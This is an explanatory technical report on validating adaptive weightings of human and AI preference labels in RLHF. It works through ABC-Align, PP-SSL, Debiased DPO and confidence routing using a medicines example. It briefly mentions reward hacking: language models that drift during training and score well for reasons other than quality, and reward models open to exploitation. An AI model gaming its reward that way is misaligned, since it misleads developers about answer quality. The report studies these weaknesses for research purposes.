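# Validating an adaptive weighting of human and AI feedback without a gold standard of human judgment

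## How is human feedback combined with AI feedback, and what would it mean to validate the combination?

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then adjusts it using feedback on its own answers. At first, most of that feedback came from people. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so developers now get much of it from other language models. A few recent methods combine the two sources with an adaptive weighting, a rule learned or updated from data that adjusts how much each source counts during training. The combination should follow human judgment more closely than AI feedback alone and cost less than human feedback alone. This is hard to check because there are few human judgments to compare it against, and people disagree about them.

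### Preference labels and reward models

The usual unit of feedback is a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same question a rater preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the label records that choice but not the reasons for it. A human label comes from a person, and an AI label comes from an AI judge, a model that stands in for a person.

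Labels cover only the answers that somebody has rated, whereas training needs scores for new ones. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference between scores affects it. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

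In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as outlined in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer starts with a model that can follow questions, collects human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimises the language model by sampling answers and scoring them with the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts far tends to produce answers that score well for reasons other than quality. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the preferences directly.

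In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the preferences instead of humans, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. The term comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model chooses between two answers using a written principle.

### Why developers mix the two

The obvious reason to combine human feedback with AI feedback is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI label costs less than a cent.

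Human and AI labels also have different kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". Errors from noise scatter in all directions and largely cancel over many labels, but errors from bias lean one way, so collecting more labels from a biased source only makes the wrong result look more certain. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, cite earlier experiments which found that AI judges favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Lambert's rule is rough, because "low-bias" fits people's judgments of their own tastes better than their judgments of facts they cannot check.

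Suppose a developer is training a model to answer questions about medicines. An AI judge rates 10,000 of its answers. Contract raters, who have no pharmaceutical training, rate 1,000 of those 10,000, drawn at random. Pharmacists rate 200 of the 1,000, again drawn at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, each label is a verdict on a single answer, acceptable or unacceptable, rather than a choice between two. The AI judge accepts 80 percent of the 10,000. On the 1,000 answers that the contract raters also saw, the verdicts fall out like this:

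| | Contract rater accepts | Contract rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge accepts | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| AI judge rejects | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The judge and the raters agree on 800 answers out of 1,000, and the judge is the more lenient of the two.

### Pooling, routing and correcting

The simplest way to combine the labels is to pool them and count each one equally. The judge accepted 8,000 of 10,000 responses and the raters accepted 700 of 1,000, so the pooled rate is 8,700 out of 11,000, or 79.1 percent. That is less than one point below the judge's 80 percent and far from the raters' 70, because the AI labels outnumber the human labels ten to one. Pooling causes the same problem in training. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out that a pooled training loss is biased unless the AI labels are perfect, and Xia and colleagues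 warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not in general remove the bias and may even reinforce it.

Another approach takes each item's final label from one source. The AI judge labels everything, and people relabel the items on which it seems least reliable. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, calls this kind of confidence-guided review the dominant way of combining people and language models in annotation. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) apply a more elaborate version to preference data. They train a reward model on the AI labels, then sort the labelled pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Pairs with weak or negative agreement are the most likely to be mislabelled, so people label from that end of the list. The method flips the AI labels at the very bottom without human review. The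 corrected data trains a new reward model, and the cycle repeats. Xu and colleagues report that this reached the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human effort, which for the medicines model would mean 600 to 700 answers instead of 10,000.

The method assumes that the judge's mistakes show up as disagreement, but consistent mistakes may not. If the judge always prefers long answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to prefer them too, and the wrong labels will be at the confident end of the list, where people check few labels. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample from that end, but it amounts to less than 0.1 percent of the data.

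The remaining approach uses human labels to measure the judge's error and then subtracts it. On the 1,000 shared answers, the judge accepted 80 percent, ten points more than the raters did. Subtracting those ten points gives 70 percent, which the raters had already found. But if the judge had accepted 82 percent of the full 10,000 and still 80 percent of the shared 1,000, the shared answers would appear slightly worse than the full set, and the corrected figure would be 72. The AI labels add information about the 9,000 answers that no person has read. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the training loss. They compute the loss on the AI labels, then subtract the average difference, on the human-labelled items, between the loss under the AI label and the loss under the human one.

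A correction measured on few human labels is noisy, and Frankel and colleagues show that, except in a special case, applying it in full leaves an error that no number of AI labels can remove. Their method therefore applies only part of the correction, which leaves some of the judge's bias in place but reduces the noise. It is an adaptive weighting in the full sense because it resets the strength of the correction as training proceeds.

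### What "validated" can mean

A developer who calls such a mixture validated could mean that the weights are right, that the combined labels match human judgment, or that the trained model is better by human judgment. People easily confuse these three claims.

Weights can only be right for some purpose. For Frankel and colleagues, the purpose is to come as close as possible, on average, to the update that training would give the model if unlimited human labels were available. Even the best weights can leave a good deal of error. Suppose an unlimited supply of AI labels alone would leave an expected squared error of 0.01, all of it bias, and the fully corrected signal would also leave 0.01, all of it noise. By Frankel and colleagues' formula, the ideal weights reduce the error to 0.005, half of what either signal would leave on its own.

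A worse problem is that no formula for the weights can correct an error that the human and AI raters share. Suppose the medicines model recommends ibuprofen to someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, without mentioning the risk of bleeding. The answer is fluent and polite, and both the AI judge and the contract rater label it acceptable. Any weighting of their labels would then also give "acceptable", a label that a pharmacist would reject.

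Even if the combined labels match human judgment, they may not produce a better model, because the labels are used to train a reward model, and an optimisation procedure then uses that reward model to train the language model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model which ranks every pair of answers correctly can still train a language model arbitrarily slowly. Training also depends on reward variance, the spread of the scores over the answers that the language model is likely to give. If the good answer scores 0.51 and the bad one 0.50, the ranking is correct, but the difference is so small that training barely changes the model.

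They also tested this on a model of 2.8 billion parameters, with another reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for human judgment. One reward model ranked answers with perfect accuracy but had a reward variance of only 0.111. Another ranked just 66 percent of the language model's own answer pairs correctly, with a variance of 0.630. The perfectly accurate one produced markedly slower improvement than the less accurate ones, as measured by ArmoRM. However, the proof of this claim covers a simplified kind of language model, and the experiment used software in place of human judges. Accurate reward models are also usually harder to exploit over long training, and a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for a developer who merely samples several answers and keeps the top-scoring one. Still, whether good labels lead to a good model needs to be tested separately. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark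 for reward models, reports a similar pattern. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good language models after reinforcement learning, and top scorers often failed to help when they had started from a different base model than the language model being trained.

A developer also cannot infer from a good model that its labels were good. Razin and colleagues found that in the first rounds of training, an imperfect reward model could produce better results than the reward that defined success in the experiment. Xu and colleagues report that models trained on their mixture outperformed models trained on the full set of human labels. If those human labels are the standard, no mixture can be more accurate than they are, so the advantage must come from something else. Xu and colleagues credit their selection of data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which studies how to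 assess and pay annotators, describes the final model's performance as an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one annotator's effort, and it is surely no better as a proxy for how good a weight is.

Claims of success "by human judgment" also need checking. Xia and colleagues measured success in summarisation and dialogue by how often a language model, gpt-4o-mini, chose the new model's output, so their results are evidence about gpt-4o-mini's choices rather than direct evidence of human judgment.

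### The circularity

Testing any of these claims requires human labels, and the developer has usually used them already. An adaptive weighting depends on an estimate of how far the AI judge departs from people, which can only come from items that people have labelled. Frankel and colleagues estimate the judge's bias from the same human-labelled batches that supply the human share of the training signal. Their theory assumes a fresh draw of human-labelled items at every step, whereas a developer with 1,000 labels will reuse the same 1,000. Checking the weights against those labels later is largely circular, because the labels helped set the weights.

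The danger grows as the rule becomes more flexible. Suppose the developer of the medicines model sets a separate weight for each of 100 classes of drug, with ten contract labels in each class, and the judge agrees with the raters 80 percent of the time in every class. By luck, the judge will match all ten labels in about 11 of the classes, since 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11. The rule will then give the judge full weight in those classes. Checking them against the same labels will show perfect agreement, although the judge is still wrong by the raters' standard on one answer in five.

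Statisticians guard against chance results by estimating on one part of the data and checking on another. Xia and colleagues do this for one component of their method, the estimate of how the human-labelled answers differ from the AI-labelled ones. But human labels are scarce, and setting aside 200 of the 1,000 contract labels leaves 800 for the weights. This protects only against chance. The same raters supplied the 200 and the 800, so the check misses the problem with the warfarin answer, as the training did. The check is weaker still if the raters can see the AI judge's verdict while they work. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites experiments in which people who were shown a model's label tended to defer to it.

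The pharmacists' 200 labels can serve as an outside check, provided nobody has used them to set the weights. But they are also the developer's best labels, so anyone who wants good weights will want to train on them, and doing so would leave no outside check. Using 100 to set the weights and 100 for the check would leave few labels for either purpose.

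## How do the methods decide how much weight human and AI labels get?

A method can combine human and AI labels in each training update by taking a weighted mix of the model changes that each set of labels would produce. It can also choose either the human or the AI label for each item. ABC-Align, by Frankel and colleagues, takes the first approach, and its rule for setting the weight is explicit enough to work through by hand.

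### Three gradients and two weights

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores disagree with the labels. At each step, the developer takes a batch of items and computes a gradient, which has one entry for every parameter of the model. Each entry shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and training moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Changing the labels on a batch changes the gradient and therefore what the model learns.

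ABC-Align computes three gradients at each step:

- H, from the human labels on a batch of n items
- J, from the AI judge's labels on the same n items
- J⁺, from the AI judge's labels on a larger batch of N other items

It combines them using two weights, a and b:

combined gradient = J + a(H − J) + b(J⁺ − J)

H − J is the change from replacing the judge's labels with human ones on the same items, so a is the share of that correction the method applies. J⁺ − J compares the judge's labels on two sets of items, and b controls how much the larger set counts. The model learns only from AI labels on the larger set when a = 0 and b = 1, and only from human labels when a = 1 and b = 0.

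Only a affects the bias. Suppose that, averaged over infinitely many batches, the human labels give a gradient of 1.0 for some parameter and the AI labels give 1.1. The difference, 0.1, is the judge's gradient bias, B. J and J⁺ both average 1.1 because both come from AI labels on the same sort of items. The difference that b multiplies therefore averages zero, while H − J averages −0.1. The combined gradient averages 1.1 − 0.1a, which is too high by 0.1 × (1 − a). In general, its bias is (1 − a)B. For a model with many parameters, B has one entry per parameter, and B² is the sum of the squared entries.

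Random errors by the AI judge can make B nonzero, just as a preference for long answers can. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 73 percent of the time, and the judge reproduces the human labels except that it flips one in ten at random. Its labels will favour the first answer only about 68 percent of the time. A reward model that learns from them will still rank the first answer higher, but it will put the two scores too close together, no matter how many AI labels it gets. Because B is an average over all items, mistakes that push a parameter up on some questions and down on others can also cancel out. For example, a judge that is too lenient about blood thinners and too strict about antibiotics could have a small B.

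### The best weight

Setting a = 1 would remove the bias, but it would also give full weight to H, and with only n human labels behind it, H may land far from its long-run average. When AI labels are practically unlimited and b takes its best value, the expected squared error of the combined gradient is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

The left-hand term is the remaining bias, squared, and the right-hand term is noise. S is the residual variance, meaning the part of the item-to-item variation in the human-label gradient that the AI-label gradient on the same items cannot predict. If the two had a correlation of 0.9, S would be 19 percent of the human gradient's variance, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The error is smallest at

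a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

Here are the results for S = 1 and B² = 0.01:

| Human labels (n) | S/n | Best weight a* | Error at a* | Error at a = 1 | Share of the error at a* that is bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 9% |

Using the judge alone would leave an error of 0.01 in every row.

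So the rule gives the AI judge more weight when there are fewer human labels to check it. This makes sense for reducing error, because a full correction from 25 labels would add noise of 0.04 to remove a squared bias of 0.01. But anyone who wants assurance about the judge would want the opposite. The developer with the least evidence about the judge's faults gives it the most weight, and most of the remaining error is then bias.

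The n in the formula counts the human labels in one training step, not all the human labels that the developer owns. A developer who collected ten times as many labels but kept the same batch size would therefore get the same a*. In Frankel and colleagues' experiments, n was 16 for reward models and 8 for DPO. With S and B² as in the table, those batch sizes would give a* values of about 0.14 and 0.07.

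The weight a* minimises an estimated error and depends only on how B² compares with S/n, so it doesn't show how well the judge, or the mixture of human and AI labels, agrees with people. A judge with B² = 0.01 gets a* = 0.5 when S/n is 0.01, and a judge with B² = 1, a hundred times worse, gets the same a* when S/n is 1. A low a* can mean that the judge is good or that the human labels are too few or too noisy to improve on it.

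### Estimating the judge's bias

Nobody knows B in advance. The obvious estimate, the square of J − H on the human-labelled batch, is too high on average. If the judge had no bias, and noise alone made the difference 0.2 in one batch and −0.2 in the next, the estimate would be 0.04 both times, although B would be 0.

Frankel and colleagues avoid this by splitting the batch in half, computing the difference separately on each half, and multiplying the two results. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so its contribution to the product averages out to zero over many batches. A real bias B appears in both halves, so the product averages B².

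Any single product can still be far off. If B = 0.1 and n = 100, a* should be 0.5. But if one half shows a difference of 0.3 and the other 0.2, the product is 0.06 and the formula gives a weight of 0.86. If the halves show 0.3 and −0.1, the product is −0.03. A squared bias cannot be negative, so the method replaces the product with zero, which sets the weight on the human correction to zero, and the model learns from AI labels alone for that step. For a single parameter, with normally distributed differences whose variance is 1 per item, this would happen in more than a third of steps. The proportion will differ for real gradients, because the method sums the products over a great many entries, but the weight is still estimated from very few labels.

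ABC-Align uses this direct estimate of B² only for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. It calculates the weight from the same batch to which it applies the weight. Frankel and colleagues point out that their error formula does not strictly apply to this update, because the weight and the gradient share the same noise. Taking the weight from the previous batch would fix this, but the weight would then lag by one step.

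For reward models and DPO, ABC-Align learns the weights a and b during training. It starts with human labels alone (a = 1, b = 0), and after each step it adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the error. It cannot observe the error directly, so it starts from the squared length of the combined gradient, which grows with noise. Squared length alone would be misleading. If the human-label gradient is 1 and the AI-label gradient is 0.5, with no noise in either, the squared lengths are 1 and 0.25, so minimizing squared length would favor the AI labels because of their bias. ABC-Align therefore subtracts 2(1 − a) times the product of the human-label gradient and the bias. For the AI labels, a = 0 and the product is 1 × (−0.5), so the subtraction adds 1 and raises their figure to 1.25. The figure for the human labels stays at 1, which is lower by 0.25, exactly B². ABC-Align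 also uses split batches to estimate this product.

Frankel and colleagues prove that, averaged over T steps, the error of the learned weights exceeds that of the best fixed pair by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps would cut this bound to a tenth. In their experiments, they smoothed the estimated product over time to steady it, which they acknowledge weakens the guarantee.

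Even perfectly tuned weights leave some bias. Training as a whole is guaranteed to bring the model toward a point where the human-label loss is nearly flat, within a margin that includes (1 − a)²B², which is 0.0064 in the row for 25 labels. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of noise but not this term. An extended version of ABC-Align keeps a running average of J − H and subtracts the missing share of it from each update, so the remaining bias fades in the long run. With the step sizes in its basic theorem, the bound after T steps shrinks only like 1/log T, so it takes a million steps to halve the bound reached after a thousand. If the length of training is known in advance, better-chosen step sizes improve the rate to T^(−1/3). With either choice, the running average needs a continuing supply of fresh human labels.

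### If the human labels are wrong

The human labels are the target for all these quantities. Frankel and colleagues call the human-labelled set "a measuring instrument" for the judge's bias, and the method has no other measurement to check that set against.

In the medicines example, suppose that the pharmacists' labels would give a gradient of 1.0 for some parameter, the contract raters' labels 1.2 and the judge's labels 1.3. The developer has only the contract raters' labels in training, so the judge's measured bias is 0.1. With S = 1 and n = 100, the best weight is 0.5 and the combined gradient averages 1.25. The remaining bias is 0.05 relative to the contract raters' labels, which the method treats as correct, but 0.25 relative to the pharmacists' labels. Collecting more contract labels could not reduce the bias relative to the pharmacists' labels below 0.2.

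If the judge's gradient were also 1.2, the measured bias would be zero, and the formula would turn off the human correction, as it would for a perfect judge. Mistakes that the judge and the contract raters share, such as accepting the warfarin answer, therefore raise the weight on the AI labels and go uncorrected.

The judge may also be right where the raters are wrong. Suppose the pharmacists' labels and the judge's both give a gradient of 1.0, but the contract raters' labels give 1.1. The measured bias is again 0.1 in size. With 100 human labels per step, the combined gradient averages 1.05, and with 1,000 it averages 1.09. More human labels make the model worse, but the method counts the change as an improvement. Splitting the batch does not help, because the same raters labelled both halves.

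### Keeping the full correction

Most related methods hold a at 1. PP-SSL, which Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, designed for models with few trusted labels and many machine-made ones, uses

combined gradient = H + λ(J⁺ − J)

This is ABC-Align's formula with a = 1 and λ in place of b. Since J⁺ − J averages to zero, the combined gradient has the same average as H, whatever λ is and however bad the judge is. A poor choice of λ makes training noisier but does not bias it towards the judge's labels.

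Shoham and colleagues derive the λ that minimises an upper bound on the noise:

λ* = N/(N + n) × σ²/(σ² + σₑ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the human-label gradient across items, and σₑ² is the variance of the difference between the human-label and AI-label gradients. With nine AI-labelled items for each human-labelled one, the left-hand factor is 0.9. If σₑ² is a quarter of σ², λ* is 0.72, and if the two are equal, it is 0.45. In practice nobody knows either variance, so PP-SSL adjusts λ during training to keep the squared length of the combined gradient small. This adjustment doesn't need ABC-Align's extra correction, because changing λ does not change the bias.

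A high λ does not show that the judge agrees with humans either. In the simplest possible model, a single number that estimates the average score of an answer out of ten, a judge that scored every answer exactly two points too high would get the largest λ the formula allows, because subtracting J removes a constant error completely. Inconsistency in the judge's errors lowers λ, but their average size does not affect it.

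Setting a = 1 increases noise. With S = 1 and 25 human labels per step, the error of any method in this family cannot fall below 0.04, while ABC-Align at its best weight reaches 0.008. At 1,000 labels the difference almost disappears. However, PP-SSL has a guarantee with no leftover bias. As training continues, the average squared gradient of the human-label loss goes to zero, and learning λ during training adds only a term that shrinks faster than the rest. This is an advantage for anyone validating a mixture, because PP-SSL is unbiased by design relative to the human labels, whereas ABC-Align depends on an estimate of bias that is very imprecise when there are few labels.

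The design assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled items come from the same distribution. Shoham and colleagues name this as a key limitation, and ABC-Align makes the same assumption. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points too high on questions about common drugs and 30 points too high on rare ones, but the contract raters saw only questions about common drugs. If half of all questions concern rare drugs, the judge's acceptance rate is 20 points too high overall. The correction will remove only 10 of those points, and the developer will have no sign that the other 10 remain.

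Debiased DPO, from Xia and colleagues, deals with one form of this problem. Human labels often come from an older dataset in which a different model wrote the answers. Debiased DPO subtracts the judge's measured error from the training loss in full. In ABC-Align's terms, a and b are both fixed at 1, so nothing adapts to the quality of the judge. But each human-labelled pair has its own weight in the measurement, a density ratio:

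w = (probability that the new model writes answer 1 / probability that the old model did) × (the same ratio for answer 2)

If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of six. Pairs that the new model would rarely produce get little weight.

These ratios can become extreme. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if each word of a 100-word answer is just 5 percent more likely under the new model, the whole answer is about 130 times more likely. A pair of such answers would get a weight of about 17,000. The theory assumes that the ratios stay within bounds, which rules out the worst cases. The weights adjust only for which model wrote the answers, not for who rated them, so a contract rater's mistake gets the full weight of its pair.

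Xia and colleagues prove that the reward of the trained model falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount proportional to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the estimated density ratio)

where v measures how flexible the model is, ν is the rate at which human and AI labels disagree, and n and N are now the sizes of the whole datasets. If the disagreement rate is 0.2, as between the judge and the contract raters in the medicines example, the middle term becomes √(v/5,000) for n = 1,000. Roughly speaking, the AI labels make 1,000 human labels worth 5,000. If the developer knows exactly how both models generate answers, the density-ratio term vanishes and the shortfall goes to zero as both datasets grow.

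This guarantee is for the reward behind the human labels, and Xia and colleagues treat those labels as accurate. The disagreement rate is also a poor measure of bias. If people choose the first answer 73 percent of the time, and a judge chooses it at random with the same probability, a human label and an AI label will differ about 39 percent of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). This judge has no bias, yet it gets a worse bound than a judge that disagrees 20 percent of the time because of a consistent error.

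Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, which estimates preference probabilities without the Bradley-Terry formula. In its bound, the judge's error and the error in the estimated answer probabilities appear only as a product, so two errors of 0.1 contribute 0.01. This makes the method less sensitive to a badly estimated density ratio, but it still takes the human labels as its target.

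### Routing by confidence

Routing gives every label a weight of either zero or one. It keeps the cheaper source's label if that source's confidence in it is above some threshold, and otherwise uses the label from a person or a stronger judge.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, apply this during reinforcement learning. They combine a reward model trained on human preferences with a language model judge that reasons before it gives a verdict and takes more compute. Reinforcement learning requires an estimate of how much better one answer is than the alternatives. They break this estimate into comparisons between two answers so that they can measure the reward model's uncertainty about each pair, and they send a pair to the judge only when that uncertainty is high. They report that this works better than sending the same number of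 randomly chosen pairs. But the only human judgment in the system is what the reward model learned, so sending a pair to the judge moves the decision further from human judgment.

The quality of the final labels depends on calibration. A source is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. Suppose the AI judge in the medicines example is confident about 7,000 of the 10,000 answers, with an average confidence of 95 percent, and pharmacists label the other 3,000. If the judge is calibrated, about 350 of its 7,000 labels will be wrong. If it is right only 80 percent of the time on those answers, 1,400 will be wrong. The developer couldn't tell the two cases apart, because the pharmacists never check those 7,000 answers.

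Calibration on average is not enough either, because the judge can still be much less accurate on one topic. Suppose 500 of the 7,000 confident answers are about drug interactions. The judge could be right on 97 percent of the other 6,500 and only 69 percent of the 500, and its overall accuracy would still be 95 percent. Nearly a third of the labels on drug interactions would be wrong, and the routing would not send them for review.

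Xu, Lu and colleagues turn to a stronger judge partly because reward models generalise poorly to inputs unlike their training data. Routing helps with such inputs only if the reward model is uncertain about them, but a model can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar question. Labelling accurately and estimating confidence accurately are different abilities, so a developer needs evidence of both.

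Routing also spoils the human labels for other uses. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40 percent of the 3,000 uncertain answers and 5 percent of the 7,000 confident ones. Its overall error rate is 15.5 percent, but a developer who measured it only on the answers that the pharmacists saw would estimate 40 percent. Feeding those labels into ABC-Align or PP-SSL would break the assumption that human-labelled and AI-labelled items come from the same distribution. Shoham and colleagues suggest reweighting to correct some mismatches of this kind, but it works only if every type of item has some chance of getting a human label, and the confident answers have no chance. The developer can fix this by also sending the pharmacists a random sample of confident answers. In a sample of 200, a calibrated judge should be wrong on about 10, while a judge that is right only 80 percent of the time should be wrong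 on about 40.

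## Is there a gold standard of human judgment to check against?

Weighting, correction and routing all require treating some set of human labels as correct. Whether any set deserves this depends on what the raters are judging, how the developer asks the question, and who the raters are.

### Preferences and facts

If users prefer short answers to long ones, no outside fact could show that they are mistaken. Apart from errors such as misclicks or lapses from fatigue, raters' judgment of these preferences is exactly what training should match. But the risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin is the same whatever raters believe, so a human label on an answer about that risk is only a measurement of the truth and can be wrong.

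A preference label often mixes judgments of clarity and accuracy. For example, someone who prefers one answer about a medicine may find it clearer, believe it is more accurate, or both.

People can also prefer an answer that they know to be false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, ran four experiments with 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one, 71 people saw pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent to be in the model's training data. One answer included a caveat that ChatGPT might not have the information, the other gave false information, and the instructions explained this. Participants still chose the false answer 247 times out of 355, or 69.6 percent. In another experiment, 80 people also had to judge afterwards whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and they still chose the false answer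 68 percent of the time.

In the other two experiments, people chose between a plain answer and the same answer with its true statements in bold and its false ones crossed out. They chose the plain version 60 percent of the time. When they had to judge a sentence afterwards, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, that share fell to 51 percent.

The result on plain text is less secure than the result on false answers. Each participant made five choices, but the significance tests treat every choice as independent. In the worst case, if each person chose the same way all five times, the preference for false answers would still be clear (p ≈ 0.001), but the 60 percent for plain text could be chance (p ≈ 0.08). The paper's breakdown by gender lists the 247 choices under the honest answer. This is probably a labelling error, because the main text and the experiment with 80 people both indicate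 the opposite.

The participants had no personal use for the answers, and someone asking about their own medicines might choose differently. They also rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that an admission of ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT. The study dates from 2024, but the model's age matters less than the question, because the participants knew which answer was false and were asked which one they preferred. If they had been asked which answer was more accurate, they would presumably have chosen the honest one.

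A weighting can therefore approach one target while moving away from the other. Suppose that 70 percent of human labels favour the false answer, roughly as in that experiment, but only 40 percent of the AI judge's labels do. If ABC-Align gives the human correction a weight of a, the reward model will on average learn from a mixture in which a share of 0.4 + 0.3a favours the false answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that share into a difference in scores:

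| Weight on the human correction (a) | Share of labels favouring the false answer | Score of false answer minus score of honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 55% | +0.20 |
| 1 | 70% | +0.85 |

Once a exceeds one third, the reward model ranks the false answer higher. Each increase in a improves the mixture's results when a developer checks it against new choices by the same people, but worsens them when the developer checks it against the facts. Each check is sound for its own target. The conflict also depends on the question. If the judge had chosen the false answer more often than people did, raising a would have improved the results of both checks.

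### When more than one rating is reasonable

Even after a developer settles on a target, an item may have no single correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it rating indeterminacy when a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. An earlier version was titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

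*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy, ambiguity and vagueness. Ambiguity means that the rater lacks context. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe "with my tablets", the right rating for an answer depends on which tablets the user takes. Vagueness means that the concept being rated has no clear definition. An accurate answer that leaves out a rare side effect might or might not be acceptable, depending on what "acceptable" means.

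Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every reasonable option. With the options "acceptable" and "unacceptable", there are two possible forced choices but three possible response sets, because a rater may tick both. Guerdan and colleagues call such a task underspecified. Adding a "maybe" option, and telling raters to pick it whenever both verdicts are reasonable, makes the task fully specified because each response set then has its own forced choice.

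They break down the forced choices that a developer sees into

O = F × E × θ*

θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they took care, so it includes real differences in how people read the item. E is the chance that a careless rater ticks something else by mistake. F describes how raters who find several options reasonable pick one when they may choose only one.

Suppose 40 percent of raters who read an answer carefully would consider it acceptable, 20 percent would consider it unacceptable, and 40 percent would find both verdicts reasonable. One in ten of those who would tick both overlooks the problem and ticks only "acceptable". The response sets are then 44 percent acceptable, 20 percent unacceptable and 36 percent both. If the developer forces a choice and the last group splits evenly, the result is 62 percent acceptable and 38 percent unacceptable. Raters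 would produce the same figures if none made errors or had doubts, and 62 percent considered the answer acceptable and 38 percent unacceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for an underspecified task, infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish between them.

Errors like those in E can be common. In one experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants who had picked the marked-up answer then had to classify one of its sentences as true, false or not factual. The marking was still on the screen, yet 26 percent of their responses were wrong.

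Forced choice can also make a good judge look worse than a bad one. Suppose people rate 100 answers. On 40 of them, they find both verdicts reasonable but choose "unacceptable" out of caution when they may give only one. Judge A produces the same response sets as people on all 100 answers, but under forced choice it accepts those 40. Judge B treats the 40 as clearly unacceptable and is wrong on 10 of the other 60. Under forced choice, judge A agrees with people on 60 answers and judge B on 90. With response sets, judge A agrees on 100 and judge B on 50.

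ABC-Align would count judge A's 40 forced-choice disagreements toward the judge's bias. That is reasonable if the developer wants the trained model to copy people's caution, but the disagreements need no correction if the developer only wants to know which answers people would find acceptable.

### How much this changes the choice of judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. For each statistic of agreement with human raters, they picked the judge that scored best and measured how well it decided which outputs to suppress and how well it estimated the number of outputs with a given property. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than judges picked by agreement on response sets.

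The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets, with β as the chance that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Suppose 35 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 65 do not. If β is 0.3, about 20 of the 65 would also accept "toxic", for a total of about 55. A developer who suppresses any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would therefore keep this comment if they counted the forced choices but suppress it if they counted the response sets.

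No one knows the right β for the people in these datasets, so Guerdan and colleagues tried the range of values they had measured in the AI judges. Those values varied widely, running from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries, for example. The 31 percent therefore shows how badly the usual check can fail if people settle doubtful cases in ways that fall within the judges' range, but the experiment does not establish whether they do.

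The first version of the paper gave a figure of 34 percent, from a smaller study of five judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at every value of β on the usual statistic, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. It was the best choice when β was 0, but at 0.3 Mistral Small was best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to suppress matched the human ones 34.5 percent less often than Mistral Small's did. Guerdan and colleagues defend 0.3 as plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. This is weak support, since the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and people's habits may differ from a model's. Even a small β mattered for some purposes, as raising it from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs.

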